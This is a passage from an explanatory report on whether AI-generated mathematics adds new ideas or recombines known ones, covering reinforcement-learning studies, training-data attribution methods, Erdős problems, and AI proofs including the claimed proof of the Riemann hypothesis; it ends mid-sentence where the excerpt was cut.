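which has no solution of that kind. The trick is to substitute *x* = *t* − 2/*t*. Nearly everything then cancels, leaving *t*⁵ − 32/*t*⁵ = 4. This is a quadratic equation in *t*⁵ with the solutions 8 and −4, and either one gives *x* ≈ 0.196.

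Accuracy on such problems was often 0% after training. The largest gain was 10 points, and in that case the model was still using the old method on problems simple enough for it to work. On problems about the rank of a matrix, training raised accuracy by 56 points where the familiar method worked but lowered it from 70% to 40% where a new one was needed. These results come from a small model with little training, so they are weak evidence about what frontier models can do. But they show that a large gain on familiar problems can come without any gain in finding new methods.

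### Learning to combine

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, attribute the failure on new combinations to training problems that never required the model to combine anything. They taught 25 functions that change strings of letters, each with a meaningless name, to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One function, for example, removes repeated neighbouring letters, so "tihess" becomes "tihes". The model first learned each function on its own. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it only for correct final answers to problems that applied one function to the result of another. The test problems used functions that had not appeared during reinforcement learning.

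After reinforcement learning on pairs of functions only, the model's accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on chains of three functions and from 1% to about 15% on chains of four. Reinforcement learning on single functions left both close to zero, which agrees with Sun and colleagues' result. When the researchers instead trained the model to imitate its own correct solutions to the same pairs, it solved only 15% of new pairs, compared with 64% after reinforcement learning.

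On chains of five, the trained model's lead over the starting model grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. This growth suggests new ability and is the opposite of Yue's pattern. On single functions and pairs, which the starting model could often solve, the lead shrank with more attempts, as in Yue's tests. Yuan and colleagues infer that the base models already did well on Yue's problems, so training put little pressure on them to develop new abilities.

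The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 95 + 18 − 14 = 99. After practising chains of string functions, a model that knew the basics of Countdown improved from about 17% to 35% on problems with three numbers. A model that had not learned the basics failed completely.

One weakness of the experiment is that the first stage trained the model only on single functions. More than half of its mistakes on chains of three functions came from ignoring the combination, which may have been a habit from that stage rather than a lack of ability.

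Later results disagree about where the ability to combine skills comes from. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended chains of calculations from two parts to between three and five, but only if the model had already seen worked examples with two parts. Without those examples, the model did not improve, even though it had the separate skills. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, report that models gain the ability from worked examples and that reinforcement learning only maintains it. But Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, found that reinforcement learning built new combinations in a transformer trained from scratch.

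The scoring rule may explain part of the disagreement. Yuan's model practised on pairs, which it could sometimes solve from the start. The model in *Select and Improve* practised on chains of three to five parts. A model with no experience of combining would hardly ever solve these, so it would have had almost no successes to learn from. If that is right, reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities step by step, but only if the model can already manage the first step occasionally.

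### The dispute in 2026

The pattern that Yue and colleagues described now has support beyond mathematics. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 base models with their finished versions on three sets of tasks that involve using tools over several turns. On a measure that adjusts for the base model's lower starting accuracy, extra attempts helped the base model more in 36 of 42 comparisons. In simulated online shopping, the base version of Gemma-4-31B completed more than 85% of the tasks at least once in 128 attempts, and the finished version only 56%. The finished version completed 26% of the tasks every time, whereas the base version completed no task every time.

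But finished models have usually had other training besides reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning may not be the only cause of the loss. The main tests also probably favoured the base models, because Oh and colleagues switched off the finished models' extended reasoning mode and gave only the base models a specially designed harness.

The order of training also seems to matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly trained base model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school word problems. When the model first learned from worked solutions, reinforcement learning improved only its reliability. Thirty-two attempts are too few to rule out the base model overtaking the reinforcement-trained one when both get more attempts.

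Reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills when the training problems reward combining them, but the model often becomes unable to solve a few problems that it could solve before. It is therefore too strong to claim either that reinforcement learning never adds abilities or that it generally expands them. None of these experiments shows it producing a new concept.

The difference between adding an ability and making an existing one more reliable is also smaller than it sounds. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, and a base model gets each step right half the time, independently of the others. It completes the proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model completes the proof in about 12% of attempts. The base model could already do every step, but 1,000 attempts would give it only about a 0.1% chance of completing the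 proof. A frontier model could therefore prove theorems that its base model would almost never prove, by performing familiar steps more reliably.

Outsiders can't easily check whether this is how frontier models find their proofs. The largest models in Oh's comparison had 35 billion parameters, and developers don't usually release the base versions of their leading models. A developer could give a base model many thousands of attempts at a theorem that its trained version has proved, and check the attempts in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. A success would show that the base model could already produce a proof. A long run of failures would be harder to interpret, because the base model in the 20-step example would probably fail 100,000 times in a row.

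## Tracing outputs back to training texts and earlier papers

Outsiders usually can't run the base version of a frontier model, but they can search for the source of a particular output in the published literature or, if the developer lets them, in the training data. A match in the literature is harder to interpret than one in the training data, because the model may not have been trained on the paper.

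### Matching words

The simplest method is to search the training data for word-for-word matches with parts of an output. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) describe a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of language models with public training data. The training data for one of these models contain 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens.

Reading all of that for every answer would take far too long, so the tool uses an index that, like a dictionary, is sorted: it orders every position in the training text by the words that follow it. To find the longest match for a phrase, the tool looks up where the phrase would go in this order. Texts that begin the same way are next to each other, so the longest match must be with one of its two neighbours. The tool repeats this search from each word of the answer, keeps the longest and most unusual matches, and shows up to ten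 documents for each. Tracing an answer of about 450 tokens takes less than five seconds.

In one example, OLMo correctly solved a problem from AIME 2024. One step of its solution calculates that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, and the tool found that step word for word in the data from the last stage of training. The calculation is standard, so the match doesn't show that the model copied it, let alone that it had seen the problem before. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents they retrieve as causes of the output.

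Word matching also misses sources that a model has reworded. Suppose a training document contains the line

slope = (y2 − y1) / (x2 − x1)

and a model writes

m = (d − b) / (c − a).

The two lines do the same calculation but share no long sequence. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on program code with changed names. OLMoTrace outperformed a rival method on seven-token snippets. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, it was 30 to 45 points behind on a measure of how high the true source ranks in the results. Each new name interrupts the match, and the short fragments between the names occur in many unrelated programs.

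The Creativity Index, from *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2024), turns this kind of search into a score that falls as more of a text matches passages on the web. The score measures originality of wording, so an old argument in fresh words would score high, as would a random string of words, while a new proof full of stock phrases would score lower.

### Estimating influence

Influence functions are meant to come closer to identifying what caused a model's answer. They estimate how the answer would change if one document had been missing from the training data. Retraining the model without that document would measure the change exactly, but this would take a separate training run for every document.

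The estimate works by asking what happens when a document counts for slightly more or less in training. For a document **x** and an answer *f*, the influence is

−∇*f* · *H*⁻¹∇*L*(**x**).

*L*(**x**) is the model's error on the document, and *f* is usually the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the answer. ∇ denotes the rates at which these change with each parameter, and *H* describes the curvature of the total training error.

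For example, suppose a model with a single parameter is trained on the numbers 2, 4 and 9, and predicts one number, chosen to minimise the squared error. That number is the average, 5. If *L* is half the squared error, then *H* is 1 and the formula gives 9 an influence of 4. Removing the 9 takes away a third of the total weight, so the estimated change in the prediction is −4/3. The true change is −2, because the average of 2 and 4 is 3. With 1,000 numbers that average 5, the estimate for removing a 9 is −0.004 and the true change is −0.004004. The approximation is good when each example is a tiny part of the data. In a language model, however, *H* is far too large to compute, so researchers have to approximate it as well.

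Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to two models from the company Cohere. They ranked 5 million documents, a sample of the training data, by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. One factual question asked for the height of the tallest mountain. The reasoning questions were simple mathematics, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line between two points. The researchers then searched the 500 most influential documents for each answer. These are the shares of questions for which they found it:

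| Model | Factual questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found the result of at least one step, such as 7 − 4 = 3, in sampled documents outside the top 500. They found a complete answer there for only one question.

The influential documents often explained how to do the calculation. For the slope questions, the top 100 included documents that gave the method in code or formulas for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others to a similar degree. Most factual questions did not share influential documents in this way, and neither did most control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning.

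Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models were applying procedures learned from many documents rather than retrieving answers. This goes beyond copying, but it still applies a known method to new numbers. The tasks were very easy, and the researchers chose ones the models could already do reliably. They concede that their sample may have missed rare documents that mattered more, though they think this unlikely for such simple arithmetic. They also left out the fine-tuning data, although the answers came from fine-tuned models.

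The reliability of the rankings is less clear. Ruis and colleagues tested the method on fine-tuning data and found that removing the documents it picked out lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of changing the data. *Under the Influence* (2026), a controlled evaluation of the method on language models' pretraining data, found that the documents the method identifies are relevant on average but don't always have the property under study. A document can rank highly because of another feature that often occurs alongside that property.

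Wording can also distort the ranking. Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi (2026) write in *Concept Influence* that methods that start from a single answer can favour documents with similar phrasing over those with similar meaning, and they propose tracing a concept inside the network instead. The control questions in the slope experiment partly guard against this, but Ruis and colleagues found that the formatting of the steps still explained some of the overlap between questions. According to *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026), any one method may give an incomplete picture, and someone acting in bad faith could pick the method whose results suit their claims.

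### Removing the data and training again

When a model is small enough, researchers can retrain it instead of relying on the estimate. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, did this with CLIP, which learns from images and their captions on the web. CLIP is good at recognising the drawings in a test called ImageNet-Sketch, while networks trained on ImageNet's photographs are poor at it. One possible reason is that CLIP's training data included very similar drawings. About 3.1% of the test drawings had near-duplicates in that data, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet. CLIP correctly labelled up to 69% of the drawings that had near-duplicates, but only 35% of those without similar training images.

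To test this explanation, the researchers found the ImageNet photograph most similar to each drawing, then removed every image from CLIP's training data that was more similar to the drawing than that photograph was. After they removed these 8.3 million of about 201 million images and retrained CLIP, its accuracy on the drawings fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained on ImageNet with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would be expected to score about 14% on the drawings. Close matches therefore explain only about 5 points of CLIP's 36-point lead.

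This is stronger evidence than a ranking, because the researchers changed the data and measured the effect. It still doesn't show that CLIP can recognise drawings without having learned from any. If the test image was a sketch of a dog, the retrained model could still learn from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs. It may have combined the two, which is the kind of recombination covered by Wiedemer's theorem. Mayilvahanan and colleagues leave this open. They did not try to remove all sketches, partly because it is unclear whether some images, such as a photograph of a tattoo, count as sketches.

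Each of these training runs took several days on eight processors, and a frontier model would take far more computation. To find out whether a proof depended on an earlier paper, a developer would also have to find and remove the paper and every other text that contains its main idea, including those that express it in different words.

### Answers already in print

Most of what is known about the sources of AI mathematics comes from people searching the literature. The best-documented cases involve the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed more than a thousand of them in scattered papers and letters. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began to list them on a website. "Open" on this list mostly means that someone looked for a published solution and did not find one. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports published solutions to ten problems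 that the site had not marked as solved.

Problem 333, about sums of sets of whole numbers, shows how easily people can mistake a known result for a new one. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced on Christmas morning 2025 that a language model had solved it. He believed it was the first Erdős problem solved by AI alone. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto, who had now made this mistake twice, asked the site's members to search the literature more carefully.

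A team led by Google DeepMind already knew about the 1977 paper, because its own system had found it. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, describe how this system, called Aletheia, tried all 700 problems then listed as open. It produced 212 answers that its own checker considered potentially correct. Mathematicians could not give a clear verdict on 12 of them. They sorted the other 200 as follows:

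| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct, but not for the problem Erdős intended | 50 |
| Correct, with a solution that Aletheia found in the literature | 5 |
| Correct, but people later found a solution in the literature | 4 |
| Correct and apparently new | 4 |

Of the 63 technically correct answers, only 13 solved the intended problem, and nine of those solutions were already in print. Two of the four new answers solved only part of a problem. The team's experts thought none of the four would be enough for a research paper on its own. One followed immediately from a published theorem. The most interesting, for problem 1051, used a classical idea, but the team found no direct precedent for it.

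The four rediscoveries are the hardest to interpret. The team read Aletheia's logs to check that it had not taken the solutions from the papers while working, but the logs cannot show what it had learned in training. Feng and colleagues use the phrase "subconscious plagiarism" for the risk that a model reproduces knowledge from its training without giving credit. Their most likely example is problem 1089, which two mathematicians had answered in a passing remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked the question. That paper is never mentioned in Aletheia's reasoning, but its sequel is mentioned many times.

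Problem 935 points the other way. It concerns the powerful part of a number, which is what remains after taking out all the primes that divide it only once. Aletheia showed that the powerful part of *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2) can be more than any given multiple of *n*². Its proof starts from the equation

*x*² − 8*y*² = 1.

Each solution gives two neighbouring numbers, *n* = 8*y*² and *n* + 1 = *x*², in which no prime occurs only once. It remains to choose solutions for which *n* + 2 is divisible by the square of a large prime. With *x* = 99 and *y* = 35, for example, the three numbers are

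- 9,800 = 2³ × 5² × 7²
- 9,801 = 3⁴ × 11²
- 9,802 = 2 × 13² × 29,

so the powerful part of their product is more than 169 times *n*². Larger primes give larger multiples.

Wouter van Doorn, a contributor to Bloom's website, had posted the same construction in November 2025 on the page for a similar problem. Aletheia's logs show that it did not open that page, and the comment was too recent to be in its training data. So an earlier text with the same idea does not prove copying. But the trick with the equation was standard, and Feng and colleagues consider the whole argument an exercise for a graduate student. Aletheia probably reached it by combining known pieces, as a person would.

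Feng and colleagues at one stage believed that nine of the solutions were new. The number fell to four as they, outside experts and finally the public found earlier sources. No solution was removed because of a mathematical error. They therefore call their classification an upper bound on novelty. Checking a proof by computer doesn't show whether the result has an earlier source. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), Lean certificates accompanied all ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026, but these only establish that the proofs are correct.

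The share of old answers in this study is probably not typical of AI mathematics today. The team thinks the problems Aletheia solved had stayed open because they were obscure, not because they were difficult. A simple solution to an obscure problem may well already be in an old paper. Everyone is much less likely to have overlooked a published solution to a famous problem, such as the 1946 unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026. For a result like that, researchers look for earlier versions of its ideas rather than of the whole answer.

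### Old methods under new names

Outside mathematics, it can be hard to say when two ideas are the same. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for copied ideas in 50 AI-written research proposals and papers about language technology. The experts scored each document from 1, for completely original, to 5, for a method that matched one or two earlier papers point by point. A 4 meant the AI had assembled much of the method from two or three earlier works without credit. The researchers asked the earlier papers' authors to check every score of 4 or 5.

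The source authors confirmed such scores for 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%. Including cases where they could not be reached, the share was 36%. Only two documents received a 1. In one confirmed case, the proposal described a "resonance graph" where the earlier paper had a "weighted adjacency matrix", and the rest of the method matched too. Reviewers had missed this when they read the same proposal for a previous study, which found that experts rated AI-written proposals as more novel than human ones.

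The reviewers in the earlier study judged novelty and feasibility, while Gupta and Pruthi told theirs to assume plagiarism and look for it. That instruction makes sources easier to find but may also lead reviewers to see copying where there is none. In four cases, the people who wrote the supposed source lowered the score by at least two points. The test included no human-written proposals, so it doesn't show whether people borrow less than models do. Most of the documents came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model.

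A score of 4 describes recombination as well as plagiarism. The same mixture of two or three methods could make a respectable paper if the paper cited them and the mixture worked better than each method alone. Omitting the citations is a fault, but it doesn't show whether the combination is new or useful.

### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no source is weak evidence that an idea is new. Gupta and Pruthi had a language model disguise the ideas of 480 published papers as new proposals, then tested whether software could detect the copying. When the software was given both the original paper and the copy, it recognised about 89% of the copies. When it had to find the original in a database first, the better of two models recognised 68.5%. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, and OpenScholar, an academic search system, detected none of the 36 copies that the researchers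 gave them.

Suppose half of all AI results have an earlier source, and a search finds 68.5% of those sources without raising any false alarms. Among the results for which it finds nothing, the share that still have a source is

(0.5 × 0.315) / (0.5 × 0.315 + 0.5) ≈ 24%.

With a detector that finds nothing at all, the share stays at 50%.

Sources can be in unexpected places. Aletheia's solution to problem 397 was nearly identical to a question from a 2012 selection test for China's Mathematical Olympiad team. Many of the documents behind the factual answers in the Cohere experiment were in other languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese. Some sources may not exist in writing. Feng and colleagues find it plausible that people had already discovered even the solutions that still seem new, but thought them too minor to publish.

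Even a perfect search for earlier versions of an answer would not show how the model reached it. For most slope questions, the influential documents did not contain the answer, but they did contain the formula. Similarly, a proof can be absent from the literature even though every step of it is familiar. Researchers can rule out copied answers by using problems with no published solutions, but a model can still solve those problems with published methods.

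Developers of frontier models can trace their models' proofs more easily than outsiders can. OLMoTrace works on any model for anyone who has all its training data, and most of the tool's code is public. A developer could publish the closest matches along with each new proof. The matches would show copied passages, but specialists would still have to look for the same ideas in different words.

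## What specialists found when they took AI proofs apart

During 2026 mathematicians rewrote and simplified several AI proofs and looked for earlier appearances of each part, to find out where the ideas came from. The proofs ranged from an argument about whole numbers that took less than a page to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was far too long for anyone to read.

### Points at distance one

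In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with a spacing of 1 gives almost 2*n* pairs. A finer grid gives more. If the spacing is 1/5, two points are one unit apart when they are five steps apart along a row or column, or three steps in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². A point well inside the grid has 12 others at distance 1 instead of four. With a spacing of 1/√1,105 it has 32, because 1,105 is the sum of two squares in four different ways.

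By choosing the spacing well, Erdős obtained about

*n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*)

pairs, where *c* is a constant. The second part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, so that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs stays below *n*^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough. The best upper limit that anyone has proved, about *n*^(4/3), dates from 1984.

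After an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026, nine mathematicians published a simplified version of the proof with their comments in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). The proof gives larger and larger arrangements of *n* points with at least *n*^(1+ε) pairs at unit distance. In their version ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so *n*^ε stays below 2 until *n* has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. The proof still refutes the conjecture because ε does not shrink as *n* grows. Other mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks, according to Quanta Magazine.

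The proof starts from Erdős's grid. If the point (*a*, *b*) stands for the complex number *a* + *bi*, the grid points become a number system in which some primes can be factorised. For example, 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*), and dividing one factor by the other gives

(2 + *i*) / (2 − *i*) = (3 + 4*i*) / 5.

This number has length 1 and is the step of three along and four up on a grid with a spacing of 1/5. Erdős's construction gets more steps of length 1 by using more primes, such as 13 and 17. But each new prime is larger than the last and requires a finer grid with more points, which cancels most of the gain.

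The model kept the primes fixed and enlarged the number system instead. In a suitable system, a single prime splits into *f* pairs of factors rather than one pair. Choosing one factor from each pair gives 2^*f* combinations, and many of these lead to steps of length 1. The number of points also grows exponentially with *f*. If an arrangement has at most *A*^*f* points and about *B*^*f* pairs at distance 1, with *B* greater than *A*, the exponent is

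log(*B*^*f*) / log(*A*^*f*) = log *B* / log *A*.

This is above 1 and the same for every *f*, so ever larger number systems give ever larger arrangements without lowering the exponent.

This could fail as the systems grow, because their whole numbers may become too thinly spread or too many of the combinations may fail to produce an actual number. Class field towers, which are sequences of number systems each containing the one before, prevent both problems. A theorem by Golod and Shafarevich shows that some of these towers never end.

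Alon and colleagues found earlier sources for most parts of the proof. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had already built infinite towers in which infinitely many primes split completely. The method for turning combinations of factors into numbers of length 1 resembles an argument that Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used for another purpose. Lenstra had used class field towers to construct codes, and others had used the towers to pack spheres in many dimensions. The new parts were two lemmas that connect the towers to the geometry, and the idea of letting the number system grow without limit in a problem about the flat plane.

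The nine commentators valued this differently. Arul Shankar thought the proof showed that models can have "original ingenious ideas". Daniel Litt called it the first autonomous AI result that he found exciting in itself. Thomas Bloom was less surprised once he saw that the construction was a natural, though far from trivial, generalisation of Erdős's own. He added that some people in the field might be disappointed, because a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed powerful new geometric tools and the counterexample did not.

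The model's proof was more complicated than it had to be, which suggests that the model worked out the construction itself instead of reproducing a finished one. The proof used many different primes and had to balance their number carefully against the size of the system. After reading it, Will Sawin saw that one prime is enough, and the published theorem of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna would also have removed the balancing.

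Quanta Magazine reports that four mathematicians, including Bloom, have since used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about whether a set of real numbers must produce many different sums or many different products. This later use is a reason to call the idea a new concept, but the number systems and towers were known long before the model combined them with Erdős's grid.

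### A problem that people had translated into probability

A set of whole numbers is primitive if none of them divides another, as with 2, 5, 9 and 21. Erdős problem 1196, from 1966, concerns how large such a set can be. One measure of its size is the sum of

1 / (*a* log *a*)

over all the numbers *a* in the set. The question is whether this sum can be noticeably more than 1 if every number in the set is very large. It cannot, as GPT-5.4 Pro proved in the spring of 2026. Liam Price, who had no formal training in mathematics, had given it the problem. The proof takes less than a page, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026).

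*AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that people who had worked on the problem began by restating it in terms of probability. The model kept the original wording, but Terence Tao told Castelvecchi that its solution implicitly linked whole numbers and probability.

A random walk shows how such a link can work. The walk starts from a huge number and keeps dividing. At a number *n*, it considers every prime power that divides *n*, and picks each power of a prime *p* with probability

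log *p* / log *n*.

From 12, for example, it divides by 2 or by 4 with probability 28% each, and by 3 with probability 44%. With a suitable choice of starting numbers, the walk visits any large number *a* with probability close to 1/(*a* log *a*), so the sum in the problem is roughly the average number of times the walk visits the set. That average cannot be more than 1, because every number on the walk's path divides all the earlier ones, and a primitive set can therefore contain at most one number from each path.

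Jared Duker Lichtman, a specialist in primitive sets, compared the model's solution to a chess opening that nobody had considered because of "human aesthetics and convention". He also called it a "Book Proof", after Erdős's idea that God keeps a book of the most elegant proofs. Litt called the solution "reasonably interesting", which he would not say of earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems. Castelvecchi counts it among the cases in which mathematicians have glimpsed something original, but notes that the models still mostly reuse techniques from the literature.

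The choice of route impressed these readers. A model that only imitated earlier attempts at this problem would likely have started with probability too. But a proof that fits on a page doesn't leave much room for new theory. François Charton, who works on AI for mathematics at AxiomMath, told Physics World in the same month that theory building was "completely out of reach" for the models. Bloom told the magazine that, as far as he knew, AI had done nothing interesting in category theory, an especially abstract field that connects distant parts of mathematics.

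### Missing credit

The ten results OpenAI released in August 2026 came from a model named Astra and, according to the company, cost a total of $2,000 in computing. One answered an old question about groups. A group is a collection of operations that can be carried out one after another and undone, such as all the ways to shuffle a pack of cards. Mathematicians try to imitate infinite groups with shuffles of finitely many objects.

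The whole numbers form a group under addition. If 1,000 people sit round a table, "add 1" can mean that everyone moves one place to the left. This imitates addition perfectly as long as the numbers stay small. It fails only at 1,000, when everyone is back where they started, and a bigger table raises that limit. A group is sofic if shuffles like this can imitate any finite part of it as closely as desired, allowing for a small share of the objects to end up in the wrong place. Every group that anyone had been able to settle was sofic until Astra's proof gave at least one that is not.

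Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, was stunned by the AI's proof until he read it as he would have read a human's. He and some colleagues then found it less novel than it had seemed. The key step combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. Fournier-Facio thinks those papers show that people had not been stuck on the question. OpenAI had said in its announcement that there had been no progress on the problems' main result for at least ten years, but it later changed that wording.

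Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, described the result as "creative and at the same time elementary". His judgement carries some weight because the result combined two sources, and he knew one of them better than almost anyone. Scientific American was less impressed and attributed the success to patience in assembling puzzle pieces rather than a profound leap.

Steven Miller of Yeshiva University made a more serious complaint about another of the ten results, which improves the best estimate of how densely equal balls can fill a space with 1,000 or more dimensions. Miller says the proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper he wrote with a collaborator, and that OpenAI presented this argument as its own. He told Scientific American that the omissions looked systematic and pointed to research misconduct. Fournier-Facio was milder about the paper on groups. He thought OpenAI's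 mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas, and he blamed the company's publicity for the exaggeration.

OpenAI replied that it takes responsibility for the correctness of the results and is "meeting the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians". It also promised small updates to the paper that week. In its reply, OpenAI did not say whether the model had learned the arguments from the earlier papers or had found them independently.

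The same difficulty had come up with the unit distance proof. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine commentators, pointed out that OpenAI's paper did not properly cite earlier, closely related ideas. When people leave out such references, their colleagues assume they didn't know the work and had the ideas independently. This assumption doesn't suit a model that is, as Wood puts it, "in some sense 'familiar'" with all the earlier literature. Victor Wang, another commentator, thought the model's reasoning showed that it had probably used the work of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. He asked whether the three mathematicians had expected an AI company to get headline results, and perhaps a lot of money, from papers they had made freely available.

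Disputes over credit provide some evidence about recombination. Miller and Fournier-Facio could both name the papers where they had seen the ideas before, which is much more precise than a general feeling that a proof looks familiar. But people with a claim to credit are also the most likely to notice a resemblance and consider it important.

### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about prime numbers. Nobody can tell from the earlier primes exactly where the next one will be, but a good formula gives the number to expect up to any number *x*. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) explains the hypothesis as the claim that the real distribution of primes never strays too far from the expected one.

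Bernhard Riemann expressed this in terms of the zeta function,

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …,

and a standard extension of it to complex numbers *s* for which the sum itself has no value. The important zeros of this function have a real part between 0 and 1. A zero with real part β makes the number of primes up to *x* swing above and below the expected number by a share of roughly

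*x*^(β − 1),

leaving out factors that change slowly. The Riemann hypothesis says that β is ½ for all of these zeros. For *x* = 10²⁴, that means a deviation of about one part in a trillion.

For more than 160 years, nobody could rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. This is a quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. For *x* = 10²⁴, it limits the deviation to about one part in a thousand. Many applications need only some fixed limit below 1. Maksym Radziwiłł, a number theorist at New York University, says that "the vast majority of consequences" of the full hypothesis follow from the weaker one.

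The result was one of 377 that OpenAI announced on the same day, and number theorists began analyzing it immediately. They had long expected that a proof would need new concepts. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof needed none, and that its decisive part was a set of hidden connections between old ones. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology described the proof as "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

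Dunn and Radziwiłł were unusually well placed to judge, because the proof relies partly on techniques they had pioneered. Dunn knew the ideas well but had not expected them to fit together in this way. Specialists had been wrong about what the problem required, so recombining known ideas can solve more than experts in those ideas believed. A specialist's opinion that some other open problem needs new concepts is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be.

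### The Riemann hypothesis

Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released his and Claude's proof of the full hypothesis as Lean code, with a four-page note instead of a paper. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the hypothesis to a family of functions related to zeta. Dozens of people rebuilt the proof within a day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

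*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the argument into three stages:

- Take a certain combination of sums over primes and subtract its expected value. The difference stays below a ceiling of *x*^(½ + 9ε), for any small ε, throughout stretches from *Y* to *Y*^(3/2) in which *Y* can be as large as one likes.
- A zero with a real part β above ½ would add a wave that grows like *x*^β to this difference. For small enough ε, the wave would break through the ceiling, so there are no such zeros.
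- The zeros lie symmetrically about ½. A zero with real part 0.4 would have a partner at 0.6, which the second stage excludes, so every real part is exactly ½.

The last two stages use well-understood mathematics, and nearly all the difficulty is in the ceiling. Alpöge modelled that part on Sergei Stepanov's method for counting the solutions of equations over finite number systems. The method constructs a polynomial with a zero repeated *m* times at every solution. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting repeats, so there can be at most *d*/*m* solutions. For instance, if the degree is 1,000 and each zero is repeated 50 times, there are at most 20 solutions.

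Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. The new proof replaces the repetition with a chain of theta lifts, which turn a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. Each lift partly substitutes for one more repetition. The chain has about √*x* lifts, or about 1,000 for primes up to a million. Claude suggested this length, and it astonished Alpöge. The unit distance proof is somewhat similar, since it also lets a known construction grow with the size of the problem.

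Much of the code reconstructs existing mathematics. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that volunteers who analyzed the code found that the final argument needs only 6.6% of it. The rest builds the tools, many of which belong to established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

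Shing-Tung Yau, who won a Fields Medal for work in geometry, told 韩 (2026), in *数学家借助AI证明黎曼猜想？*, that people had already thought of all the methods and that the AI had combined them to take a big step forward. He therefore expects mathematicians to understand the proof fully within five years. James Maynard, a number theorist and Fields Medalist, compared the proof to the last stretch of a long run in which mathematicians had covered most of the distance. He thinks AI still depends heavily on existing theory and would struggle with a problem beyond it. Xu Wenqiang, a mathematician at Tsinghua University, was not sure how many original ideas of historic importance the proof contains.

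All three spoke on the evening of 21 November, one day after the release, when nobody could have read the proof. Yau's opinion was therefore an informed guess based on the short note, the news and his knowledge of the field. Xu's doubt better fits the evidence available that evening. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, a history of how mathematicians accept proofs, likewise says that the community has not yet absorbed the argument.

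There has been a lot of progress since then. These are the main versions:

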